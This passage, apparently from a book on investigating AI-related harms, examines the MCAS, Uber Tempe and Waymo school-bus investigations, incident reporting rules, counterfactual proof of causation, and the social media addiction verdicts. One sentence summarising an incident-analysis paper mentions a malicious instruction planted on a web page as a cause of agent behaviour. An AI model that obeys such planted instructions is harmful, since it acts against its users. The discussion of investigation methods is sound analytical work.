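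The two inquiries treated blame differently. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian safety committee, warns that using it for any purpose other than safety could be misleading, and that its recommendations never imply blame or liability. The House report, written by the House committee's Democratic staff, concludes that Boeing failed in designing the plane and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, failed in overseeing Boeing. The House report is more useful for holding Boeing responsible, but without the recorder data, nobody would have known to ask for documents about MCAS.

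The NTSB took part in both foreign investigations and, before they finished, sent the FAA seven recommendations about the assumptions behind the plane's approval. According to an NTSB press release, the agency's chairman said the crews had faced several alarms at once and had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed they would.

Boeing changed the software so that MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up. Boeing also rewrote the manuals and training. In January 2020 it stopped opposing simulator training for MAX pilots, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

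Disclosing a hidden component is not always enough to prevent another accident. Boeing told airlines about MCAS in November 2018, after the first crash. The second crash came four months later, with the same software still installed.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system relied on machine learning to recognize objects and on fixed rules written by engineers to decide what to do about them. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

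The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the system's own data to follow its last seconds.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
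| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 | Recognized an emergency and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been and had to work out her direction of travel from scratch. Uber had added a one-second delay before hard braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the system was not allowed to brake hard just to make the crash less severe. The car was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and braking at the system's own limits would have stopped it in about 140 feet.

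The system did not sound an alert to the operator when it withheld braking. The woman crossing the road couldn't have known that Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. Arizona's government had no safety approval process through which it would have learned of these design choices.

The records were damaging for the operator as well as for Uber. A camera inside the car showed her looking down until about a second before the crash, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. The Board found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because of her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate measures against the inattention that automation encourages. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one and rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown what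 they were doing. The Board also cited the pedestrian, who had drugs in her blood and was crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

The criminal courts punished only the operator. A grand jury charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, which had settled privately with the victim's family within weeks of the crash.

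This looks like the moral crumple zone that Elish described, in which the nearest human absorbs the blame. But the Board's one-sentence statement of cause also starts with the operator, and anyone who read only that sentence would probably agree with the prosecutors. None of the Board's six recommendations, however, concerned the operator personally, because changing her behavior would not make anyone else's test car safer. Two went to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to the association of state vehicle officials and one to Uber. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study that the Board's chairman commissioned well before the crash, had urged the Board to broaden its statements of cause, and the Tempe crash is a good reason to do so.

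After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept the Volvo's own braking available during tests. It also changed the software to keep an object's movement history after reclassifying it. The city of Tempe replaced a decorative brick path on the median, which had looked like a place to walk, with rocks.

### Waymo and the school buses

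Waymo, whose driverless taxis rely heavily on machine learning to drive, is now the subject of a similar inquiry. In several US states, its cars have illegally passed school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing to let children on or off. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

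Investigators should keep looking after they find software, because a person may have contributed to the error. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one such case. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It sent a remote assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, including one that was following the Waymo. A witness at the roadside would probably have blamed the software, since the person who gave the wrong answer was more than a thousand miles away.

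The school district is a party to the NTSB's investigation alongside Waymo. Its buses carry cameras, so it has its own evidence and doesn't depend on Waymo's account. In a pricing investigation, the equivalent would be a consumer group with its own screenshots.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can seek recalls, is investigating separately. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to fix the software. It told NHTSA that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could set off again too early (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo had finished installing the fix on November 17 and believed its cars now did better than human drivers, but the Austin district reported five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In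 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Talk1370 reported that the agency has added another incident, from March 25, to the same investigation.

### A procedure for prices, routes and feeds

An investigator of a price, a route or a feed can use most of this method. The main difference is that the Tempe investigators knew from the start that the car had an automated driving system, whereas someone looking into a strange price or a wrong turn must first find out whether an AI component acted.

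| | Check whether a component acted | Save at once | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Compare the price with the store's dated price list and rule out a clerk's mistake | The price record and what other customers saw that hour | Receipts, screenshots, a matched test |
| Routing | Find out whether the app was giving directions and the driver was following them | The route offered, the alternatives and the map edition | Phone location history, dashcam video, road-closure notices |
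| Ranking | Find out whether the feed displayed the item, or whether the person searched for it or got it from a friend | The items on the screen, their order and the software version | Screen recordings, the user's exported data, test accounts |

Suppose the invented courier's car ended up in the river after the app suggested crossing Mill Bridge. The app's record proves only that it offered the route. If the phone's location history shows that the courier had left that route two miles earlier and was driving home from memory, the app's outdated map did not cause the accident. If the courier was following the directions, the investigation can continue as follows.

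1. Preserve the evidence before anyone repairs anything. The map company will want to delete the bridge immediately, and it should, but only after saving a copy of the old map and the settings. The delivery company must also suspend any automatic deletion.
2. Bring in everyone who holds part of the explanation. Here that means the delivery company, the map company and the county that owns the road. Their engineers can explain the systems and check the facts, but should not write the conclusions.
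3. Build one timeline. Each company's records use its own clock and its own labels, so the investigator should match them on an event that appears in all of them, such as the moment the app sent the route.
4. Check the companies' account against records they don't control. The phone calls did this in the blackout, and the buses' cameras did it in Austin.
5. Establish what each person could have known at each moment. The courier saw a blue line on a screen. Somebody at the map company may have had an unread message from the county saying that the bridge was gone.
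6. List every condition whose absence would have prevented the harm or made it smaller, including settings that people chose and warnings that nobody passed on. Whether the map entry in fact caused the crash, and how to divide responsibility for it, need separate proof.
7. Send a recommendation to each organization that could change one of those conditions, and later check whether the change worked. NHTSA's second look at Waymo's cars is an example.

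A pricing investigation can follow the same order. However, if a company ends a price test on the day a journalist calls, the test's settings may be lost unless someone saves them first.

Incidents involving ranking software are harder to investigate. There may be no single failure to find, because the software was supposed to show people whatever kept them watching. The blackout investigators had a similar difficulty with the trees, which had grown normally, so they asked who had been responsible for trimming them. For a feed, investigators can ask who chose the goal, what warnings that person had received about its effects, and who could have changed it.

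### Why hidden components go unreported

An investigation can begin only after someone reports an incident. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
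- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The supplier must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline is counted from the day the supplier learns of the incident.

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
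| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The supplier can send an incomplete report first and fill in the rest later. It must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Deployers that identify a serious incident must tell the supplier immediately.

These duties will reach few hidden components because, like the Act's logging duties, they cover only high-risk systems. A death like Philip Paxson's would be serious enough to report, but the navigation app probably isn't high-risk, and grocery pricing meets neither condition. California's reporting law, in force since January 2026, is narrower still. It applies to developers of the most powerful AI models and concerns critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model. Developers must report these within 15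 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Even a broad duty has a weakness, because its deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the harm. People who don't know about a component won't tell its supplier that it hurt them. The supplier may see nothing unusual in its logs either, since a route across a missing bridge looks like any other until somebody reports the accident and mentions the app.

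The two NHTSA investigations of Waymo show that a regulator may learn of an incident only through the press if no rule requires the company to report it. US rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, the company reported it on January 23, 2026, and the regulator opened an investigation five days later, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The school bus investigation began in October 2025 with a news report about a car in Atlanta. The opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, lists one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. The car had driven close to children who were getting off the bus but had not hit anyone, so the crash rules did not require Waymo to report it.

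Public databases fill some of the gap. The AI Incident Database, online since 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors link each incident to published reports, most of them from the press. The OECD runs a monitor that scans news stories automatically. Both help investigators find out whether something similar has happened before, which is often their first question. But they can include only what someone has noticed and reported. Instacart's price tests, for example, could hardly have appeared in either one as a harm to shoppers before people started comparing prices. The number of entries may also rise because journalists are paying more attention, even if AI is not causing more harm.

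It would help to require companies to report near misses and errors they find themselves, such as a map entry that sent 300 trips toward a closed bridge before a driver turned back and complained. It would also help to have a complaint form that doesn't ask which AI system was responsible. Someone who paid too much or drove into a river can describe what happened, when and on which app, and the authority can then look for the component.

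### Whether AI needs its own investigators

Writers on technology have long wanted a software equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman was calling for a National Algorithms Safety Board in the 2010s. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out that existing incident collections rely mostly on public information, which leaves out the records that would explain an agent's behavior. They want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and to give them to investigators on request. They propose that investigators look for causes in the system, in its circumstances (such as a malicious instruction planted on a web page) and in the agent's reasoning, as when it misunderstands a request.

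The best argument for a dedicated investigative body is that harms often involve more than one company, as the attack on Hugging Face did. A grocer and its pricing supplier could each investigate half of a problem and never compare results. A public investigator could require both to produce their records and would have no reason to favor either company's account.

There are several serious objections, and experience with the NTSB supports some of them.

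The most obvious problem for a body that investigates AI incidents is capacity. The US National Transportation Safety Board responds to more than 1,200 aviation events a year with fewer than 100 investigators, according to *Fly By*, an Arnolt Center journalistic investigation that questions how independent the Board can be while relying on outside help. An AI body would have far more possible cases and would rely even more on companies, because often only the supplier can run its own model. Investigators could reduce this dependence by replaying stored decisions themselves, but somebody would have to pay for the computers and expertise.

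An investigation at the NTSB's pace would also be too slow for some AI components. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects a preliminary report within about 30 days and the final one 12 to 24 months later. An airliner's design changes little in that time, but a pricing model may have changed every night. A new body would need to publish its factual findings within weeks and its analysis later.

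A third objection is political, because the government could dismiss the board's members. The United States created a similar board for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 and examined major hacking incidents. Officials and company experts sat on it, and it had no power to compel evidence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks. A board this easy to dismiss offers little protection to people harmed by a powerful company, so the NTSB's fixed terms and its basis in an act of Congress would be worth copying.

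Others argue that AI doesn't need its own board because transport, medicine and consumer protection already have regulators. This is convincing for Waymo, since the NTSB and NHTSA understand roads and can learn about software, but much less so for a social network's feed or a grocer's price test, which no agency investigates the way the NTSB investigates a crash. The FTC can demand information from companies, but it does so to enforce the law, and a company facing a possible lawsuit has a strong reason to say as little as it can.

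A small specialist team that any existing regulator could call in would address much of this. It would thoroughly investigate a few cases, chosen for how much others could learn from them, and it would not need to decide in advance what counts as AI. If the team copied the NTSB's bar on using its conclusions in damages suits, it should publish all its factual findings, because people harmed by a hidden component usually have no other evidence. An overcharged shopper, for example, may have only a receipt, without anything like the debris that a family's expert can examine after a plane crash.

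## Showing that the component caused the harm

Investigators may find that a hidden component was running just before a harm and still not know whether it caused the harm. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened anyway, so someone has to work out what would have happened without the component, or with a different setting. Lawyers and statisticians call this the counterfactual.

How hard it is to show that a component caused harm depends on where the harm occurs. Software adds a surcharge inside the company's own computers, so a stored record can contain the price the customer would otherwise have paid. Routing software affects roads, where thousands of other drivers react to it, so its own effect is harder to isolate. A ranking system affects people's moods and opinions, and nobody can rerun those to see what they would have been without it.

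### Prices: subtract the default

Hillside Market, the invented grocer, showed one shopper eggs at $4.79. The price on its own list was $3.99, so the software added 80 cents. Suppose its decision records for that hour cover five shoppers.

| Shopper | Price shown | Default price | Difference | Bought the eggs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4.79 | $3.99 | +$0.80 | Yes |
| B | $4.39 | $3.99 | +$0.40 | Yes |
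| C | $3.99 | $3.99 | none | Yes |
| D | $3.59 | $3.99 | −$0.40 | Yes |
| E | $4.79 | $3.99 | +$0.80 | No |

Each row gives one person's result, and no statistics are necessary. But an investigator who had only the receipts would miss E, who saw the high price and left without eggs. E's loss was the burden of going without eggs or buying them elsewhere, rather than 80 cents, and the only evidence of it is a record of the price shown on the screen.

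Hillside might argue that, across its four sales, the software brought in only 80 cents more than the list price would have, or 20 cents a customer. This is a poor defense against A's claim of being overcharged, because D's discount does nothing for A. The defense would be stronger if A also got 50 cents off crackers in the same order. Investigators should therefore calculate the loss on a person's whole basket before they conclude that the person was overcharged.

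The harder dispute is about which counterfactual to use. If Hillside had to charge everyone the same price, it might not choose $3.99. Charging $4.19 would have brought in the same total from the four buyers. Measured against that price, A lost only 60 cents, and C, who seemed unaffected, saved 20. This comparison is better for judging whether personalized pricing is good or bad for shoppers in general, but the $3.99 default is better for compensating one shopper. Hillside chose the default and was willing to sell eggs at that price that afternoon, whereas the $4.19 comes from a model that each side's experts would adjust to suit their client.

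The answer can depend heavily on the default. If the standard price for Instacart's Washington eggs was $4.59, the shopper who saw $4.79 lost only 20 cents, and the one who saw $3.99 got a 60-cent discount.

Subtraction fails if the component has also influenced the default. When many landlords in a city use the same rent-setting software, it may already have raised the "ordinary" rent next door. Someone would then have to rely on statistical proof after all, comparing rents before and after the landlords adopted the software or comparing similar cities.

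### A crash: change one input and run it again

Proving that a route suggestion caused an accident takes several steps, and software makes one of them unusually easy to test. In the invented courier example, the app suggested crossing Mill Bridge, which no longer existed. Investigators can replay the app's decision from its stored record, changing only the bridge's map entry from "open" to "closed." If the app now picks the county road, the outdated entry caused it to suggest the bridge.

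They can then restore the wrong entry and turn on the setting that accounts for the age of map entries. If the route again follows the county road, the delivery company's choice to ignore the age of the data also mattered. The map entry and the setting would both be contributing causes, because the courier would have avoided the bridge if either had been different.

Running the software again does not show how the courier would have behaved, but past trips can show whether this courier usually followed the app's directions. A defense lawyer might argue that a courier with no app would have taken the bridge out of habit, so the app made no difference.

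In a negligence case, a court normally asks what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care, not what would have happened without its product. A careful map company would have shown a collapsed bridge as closed. A driver who trusts an app has also stopped looking for other information, so the app's absence would have changed his behavior too. The family of Philip Paxson, who allege that Google Maps sent him across a collapsed bridge, would face the argument that he would have crashed even without the app. The choice of comparison can decide such a case before anyone examines the data.

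### A city: the Google Maps experiment

Routing software can also slow traffic or send it down residential streets without causing a crash. Replaying one trip does little to show whether the software caused these harms, because rerouting thousands of drivers changes the traffic for everyone else.

An ordinary randomized test has the same problem. If a company steered half its drivers away from a jammed highway, the other half would face less traffic, so comparing the two halves would miss much of the benefit. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) addresses this problem on the internet, where data streams compete for space much as cars do. One solution is a switchback experiment, which alternates the whole system between two versions and compares the periods.

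Google ran a six-month switchback experiment on drivers in ten large US cities. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the design and results, which appeared in *Nature Cities*. In each city, the researchers chose about 100 regularly congested stretches of road. On treatment days, Google Maps penalized these roads when choosing routes, which favored alternatives with similar travel times and similar kinds of road. On control days it worked as usual. Fewer than 2% of the trips that Google observed got different directions as a result.

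Speeds on the chosen roads rose by a median of about 2%, and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all the roads the experiment affected, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. The researchers estimate that this could save thousands of tons of greenhouse gas emissions per city per year.

No driver could have noticed the change, because a 20-minute trip entirely on affected roads would have been only about four seconds shorter. If the same trip normally varies by about three minutes from day to day, a driver would have to time some 64,000 trips to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At two trips a day, that would take nearly 90 years, and the driver would also have to know which days were treatment days. Google could measure the effect because it had data on trips across a whole city and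 controlled when the treatment was on.

Arora and Kreidieh don't report how much time the detours added to drivers' trips, or whether Google told anyone in the ten cities about the experiment. The alternatives had "similar travel times," so the typical delay was probably small. Google should be able to calculate it for each trip, much as Hillside could, by comparing the predicted time on the suggested route with the predicted time on the route the app would otherwise have picked. That comparison would be worth publishing because only Google Maps users were given detours, though other people also benefited.

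Readers discussing the experiment online asked whether Google had consulted city planners and whether an ethics board had reviewed it. US rules on research with human subjects mainly cover federally funded work and trials of drugs and medical devices, so a company can usually change its own app without ethics review. Other readers worried about streets that planners never designed for through traffic. The published speeds don't settle that concern, because a family on a quiet road cares more about noise and children crossing than about whether cars move 0.35% faster.

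The method can understate the effect, because drivers who discover a good detour on a treatment day may take it again the next day, which makes the two kinds of day look more alike. It also isn't a good way to find one neighborhood that got much worse, because the statistical model combined information across cities and hours. This makes the averages steadier but tends to pull unusual places toward the average.

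### What simulations add

Most researchers can't switch a city's routing on and off, so they simulate it. The results depend heavily on whose trips they count.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and compared the routes of Google Maps users with the ones they would otherwise have driven. Users saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their CO2 emissions on average. Those the app sent on a different route saved 12.5% and 3.4%. Google researchers produced these figures about their own company's product, using traffic data from the pandemic, when roads were emptier.

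*Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) models how traffic and emissions across a whole city change as more drivers follow navigation apps. When few cars are on the road, the apps find good routes and emissions fall, but when many people use them, drivers crowd onto fewer roads, which concentrates congestion and emissions in particular areas. The researchers found this pattern in every city and with every navigation service they tested. A related paper, *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities*, reproduced it in simplified settings, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one city's layout.

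Both findings can be true, because the average user can get home sooner while some streets get a lot more traffic. A simulation can show that the apps can cause this, but not that they caused the jam outside a particular house last July.

Residents of Los Gatos, a California town next to the highway to the Santa Cruz beaches, have complained for years that navigation apps send summer traffic through their streets. A switchback test could check this. The app companies would stop suggesting the town's streets as a shortcut on randomly chosen weekends, and the town would count cars with its own equipment. The town would not have to rely on the companies' data, but it would need the companies to agree to the test or a regulator to order it.

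### Feeds: from a group to one person

A platform with good records could reconstruct the feed a teenager saw and the one a different ranking system would have produced. But it couldn't show how the teenager would have felt after seeing the other feed. So the evidence has to come from groups of people, and someone then has to draw a conclusion from it about one member of the group.

Epidemiologists start with relative risk, or *RR*, which is the risk of an illness among people with an exposure divided by the risk among similar people without it. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 teenagers who don't use a certain feed become depressed, compared with 130 of every 1,000 who do. The relative risk is 1.3. The feed accounts for 30 of the 130 cases, so if we know only that a teenager used the feed and became depressed, the chance that the feed was the cause is 30/130, or 23%. The general formula for this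 probability of causation is

(*RR* − 1) / *RR*.

A relative risk of 2 means a 50% probability that the exposure caused the plaintiff's harm. Plaintiffs in civil cases normally have to show that causation is more likely than not, so this evidence is enough on its own only if the risk more than doubled. Some US courts have applied this threshold. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected evidence that the anti-nausea drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, partly because the plaintiffs' experts couldn't show that it doubled the risk.

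A component that multiplies a risk by 1.3 could cause thousands of extra cases across a country, yet on this reasoning every person harmed would lose in court. The formula can also understate the probability of causation in several ways.

One is that a feed may help some people and harm others. If it prevented 20 of the original 100 cases, perhaps by connecting lonely teenagers with friends, and caused 50 new ones, the total would still be 130. The formula would still give 23%, although the feed caused 50 of the 130 cases, or 38%.

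The harm may also fall on a small group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users scroll late into the night, and the feed raises the number of cases among them from 10 to 40 but has no effect on anyone else. The relative risk for all users is still 1.3, but for the night-time users it is 4, which makes their probability of causation 75%. A lawyer for one of them therefore needs a study of night-time users.

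A feed may also bring an illness forward. Someone who would have become depressed at 19 may become depressed at 14 instead and lose five years of good health. A study that counts everyone who has been depressed by age 20 would find no difference.

The formula can also give too high a figure if the relative risk comes from a survey. Depression may lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones, or trouble at home may cause both. The formula works only if the feed itself caused the difference in risk, and a randomized experiment is the best way to find out whether it did.

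### Experiments on feeds

The largest experiments on mood took people off the platforms entirely. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid more than 35,000 US adults to deactivate Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election, some for six weeks and the rest for only the first week. The six-week group scored better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Facebook effect is so small that a random person from the six-week group would score better than a random person from the one-week group about 52% of the time.

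As a rough calculation, suppose that scores follow a bell curve, that Facebook lowers everyone's score by the same 0.06, and that the unhappiest tenth of those who stayed off count as "depressed." Then about 11% of those who came back would count as depressed. The relative risk is about 1.1, so the formula gives a probability of causation of about 10%, and an individual plaintiff with only this evidence would lose easily. But the experiment measured adults for only a few weeks, and a lawyer for a badly affected user would attack the assumption that Facebook affects everyone equally.

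Leaving a platform removes messages, photos and advertisements along with the ranking system. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) isolated the ranking by randomly giving some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual machine-learned ranking. Over three months around the 2020 election, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content, but their political attitudes did not change measurably.

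Meta collaborated on that study and supplied the data. Bagchi and colleagues later reported in *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed its normal ranking around the election to reduce untrustworthy news. If so, the experiment compared the time-ordered feed with this temporary version of the algorithm, and the result may not hold for the usual one.

Studies that did not depend on the platform have found effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 X users to install a browser extension that moved hostile political posts up or down their feeds for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. This changed their feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The extension is also valuable because it lets outsiders test a ranking system without the company's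 permission.

Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 US users to the ranked or the time-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved toward more conservative positions on several issues, but people who switched away from it didn't move back. According to the researchers, the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off. So if someone tests causation by switching a component off and nothing changes, the component may never have mattered, or its effect may have lasted after it was switched off.

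The participants in all these experiments were consenting adults, and only their own feeds changed. Their friends still saw the usual feed and presumably still talked about it. A court deciding what years of use did to a child would have to extrapolate far beyond these results.

### What the juries decided

In early 2026, a Los Angeles jury heard a case against Meta and YouTube brought by a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said the platforms' addictive designs had harmed her as a minor. US law protects platforms from claims over other people's posts, but it did not stop this case because her lawyers challenged the companies' own design choices. Causation was central to the trial, according to an attorney analysis published by Thomson Reuters (2026). Jurors had to decide whether the design had injured her or the causes lay in her own life and background.

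The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube required jurors to decide whether the company was negligent "in the design or operation of YouTube" and whether its negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. Further questions covered the company's duty to warn. The jurors were not asked for a relative risk. Under California's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause.

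This test works better for feeds than the formula does. The formula counts only cases that would not otherwise have existed, but under this test a juror can find that a platform made an existing depression worse. Jurors also hear about one person, including when she started, how much she used each app and what else was going wrong in her life. The plaintiff must still persuade them that the platform more likely than not contributed to her harm, so the test changes what she must prove but not the standard of proof.

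On March 25, after nine days of deliberation, the jury answered yes for both companies. MLex, citing the plaintiff's lawyers, reported that ten of the twelve jurors sided with her. A California civil case requires nine. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta was to pay 70% of each amount and YouTube 30%.

Jurors judged the design or operation of each platform as a whole, so their verdict could rest on notifications, autoplay, endless scrolling or the ranking system. An engineer who wanted to prevent similar harm could not tell from the verdict form which of these to change.

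Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the idea of addiction behind the verdicts. The small average effects in the experiments support some caution. But a small average for adults is compatible with a serious injury to one heavily exposed child, and the jurors had to decide only about K.G.M. More worrying, jurors who sympathize with a plaintiff may find that almost anything in a troubled childhood was a substantial factor.

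The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta and YouTube both appealed in July (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026). Neither appeal has produced a ruling yet.

Later cases have so far added little to the one contested verdict that other plaintiffs can rely on, because the parties keep settling. In July a Florida teenager who had settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap dropped his case against Meta days before trial (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). A second Los Angeles trial began in late October with two young plaintiffs. Meta settled with one during jury selection (*Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap*, 2026), and Snap settled with both a few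 days later (Reuters, 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). Engadget's *YouTube settles early test case over social media harm to children* reports more than 3,300 similar lawsuits in California's state courts and another 2,600 in federal court there.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found against Meta without having to decide what caused any child's illness. The state had accused the company of misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. Jurors imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). That is 75,000 violations, and counting them is much easier than working out how the platforms affected each child.

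### When individual proof fails

Sometimes the evidence shows that a component harmed many people but not which ones. The law then has to either let the company avoid liability or depart from the rule that each plaintiff proves their own case. The table below compares the options for 1,000 people who used a feed, of whom 100 would have become ill anyway. Each illness costs $10,000.

| | Relative risk 1.3 | Relative risk 3 |
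|---|---|---|
| People who become ill | 130 | 300 |
| Illnesses the feed caused | 30 | 200 |
| Cost of those illnesses | $300,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Company pays if each plaintiff must show more than 50% | Nothing | $3,000,000 |
| Company pays if it must disprove causation and can't | $1,300,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Company pays in proportion to risk | $300,000 | $2,000,000 |

The usual rule makes the company pay too little when the risk is modest and too much when it is large.

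A group remedy avoids the question of whether the component harmed a particular person. A state or a class of users recovers money for the harm as a whole, and a court can also order changes to the product. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the deal the federal judge approved included 29 states, perhaps because others had sued elsewhere.

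The main objection is that the money may never reach the people who were hurt. A state can spend its share on counseling for every student, which helps the 30 who became ill because of the feed no more than anyone else. California Courts Newsroom's *Meta settlement leaves thousands of youth-harm cases unresolved* (2026) notes that legal observers expect the agreement not to bind individual plaintiffs. Those people could still sue, but each would have to prove that the feed caused their harm.

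Shifting the burden of proof makes the company show that its component did not cause the harm. In a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove who had fired it, so the court required each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold after December 9, 2026, lets a court presume causation if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. The company can rebut that presumption. The directive is limited to death, injury and damage to property, so it doesn't cover an 80-cent overcharge.

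The objection to shifting the burden of proof is that the company may be no more able to prove its case than the plaintiff was. Meta can't show what a teenager's life would have been like without Instagram either, so it would pay for 130 illnesses after causing 30, as the table shows. Shifting the burden is much fairer when the company could have kept the missing evidence. If Hillside deleted its default prices, or the map company did not save the old map, a court could reasonably assume that the evidence would have hurt the company's case.

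Proportional liability makes the company pay each ill person a share of their loss equal to the probability of causation. With a relative risk of 1.3, that probability is about 23%, so a person who lost $10,000 receives about $2,300. The company's total payments equal the harm it caused, so it has an incentive to reduce even small risks.

But nobody receives the right amount. The 30 people the feed made ill get less than a quarter of their losses, and 100 others get money for an illness the company did not cause. Britain tried something close to this for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In 2006 its highest court limited each former employer's liability to its share of the risk, so victims were not fully compensated if other employers had gone bankrupt. Parliament reversed the ruling for that disease within three months.

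A proportional rule also needs a relative risk that a court can trust. Researchers had decades of data on exposed workers for mesothelioma, but for children and ranked feeds they would have to start with experiments that no one could ethically run for years, or with records that only the platforms hold.

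## Dividing responsibility among suppliers, deployers and users

When investigators find that a component contributed to a harm, they usually find other contributors too. Five questions help decide how much responsibility each one bears: who controlled the component, who could foresee the harm, who had been warned, who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, and who profited. The answers can point to different parties, as they do in the death of Philip Paxson.

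### The bridge over Snow Creek

On September 30, 2022, Paxson was driving home from his daughter's birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina. It was dark and raining, and he didn't know the neighborhood. His family alleges that Google Maps directed him over a bridge that had collapsed in 2013. His Jeep fell about 20 feet into Snow Creek, and he drowned.

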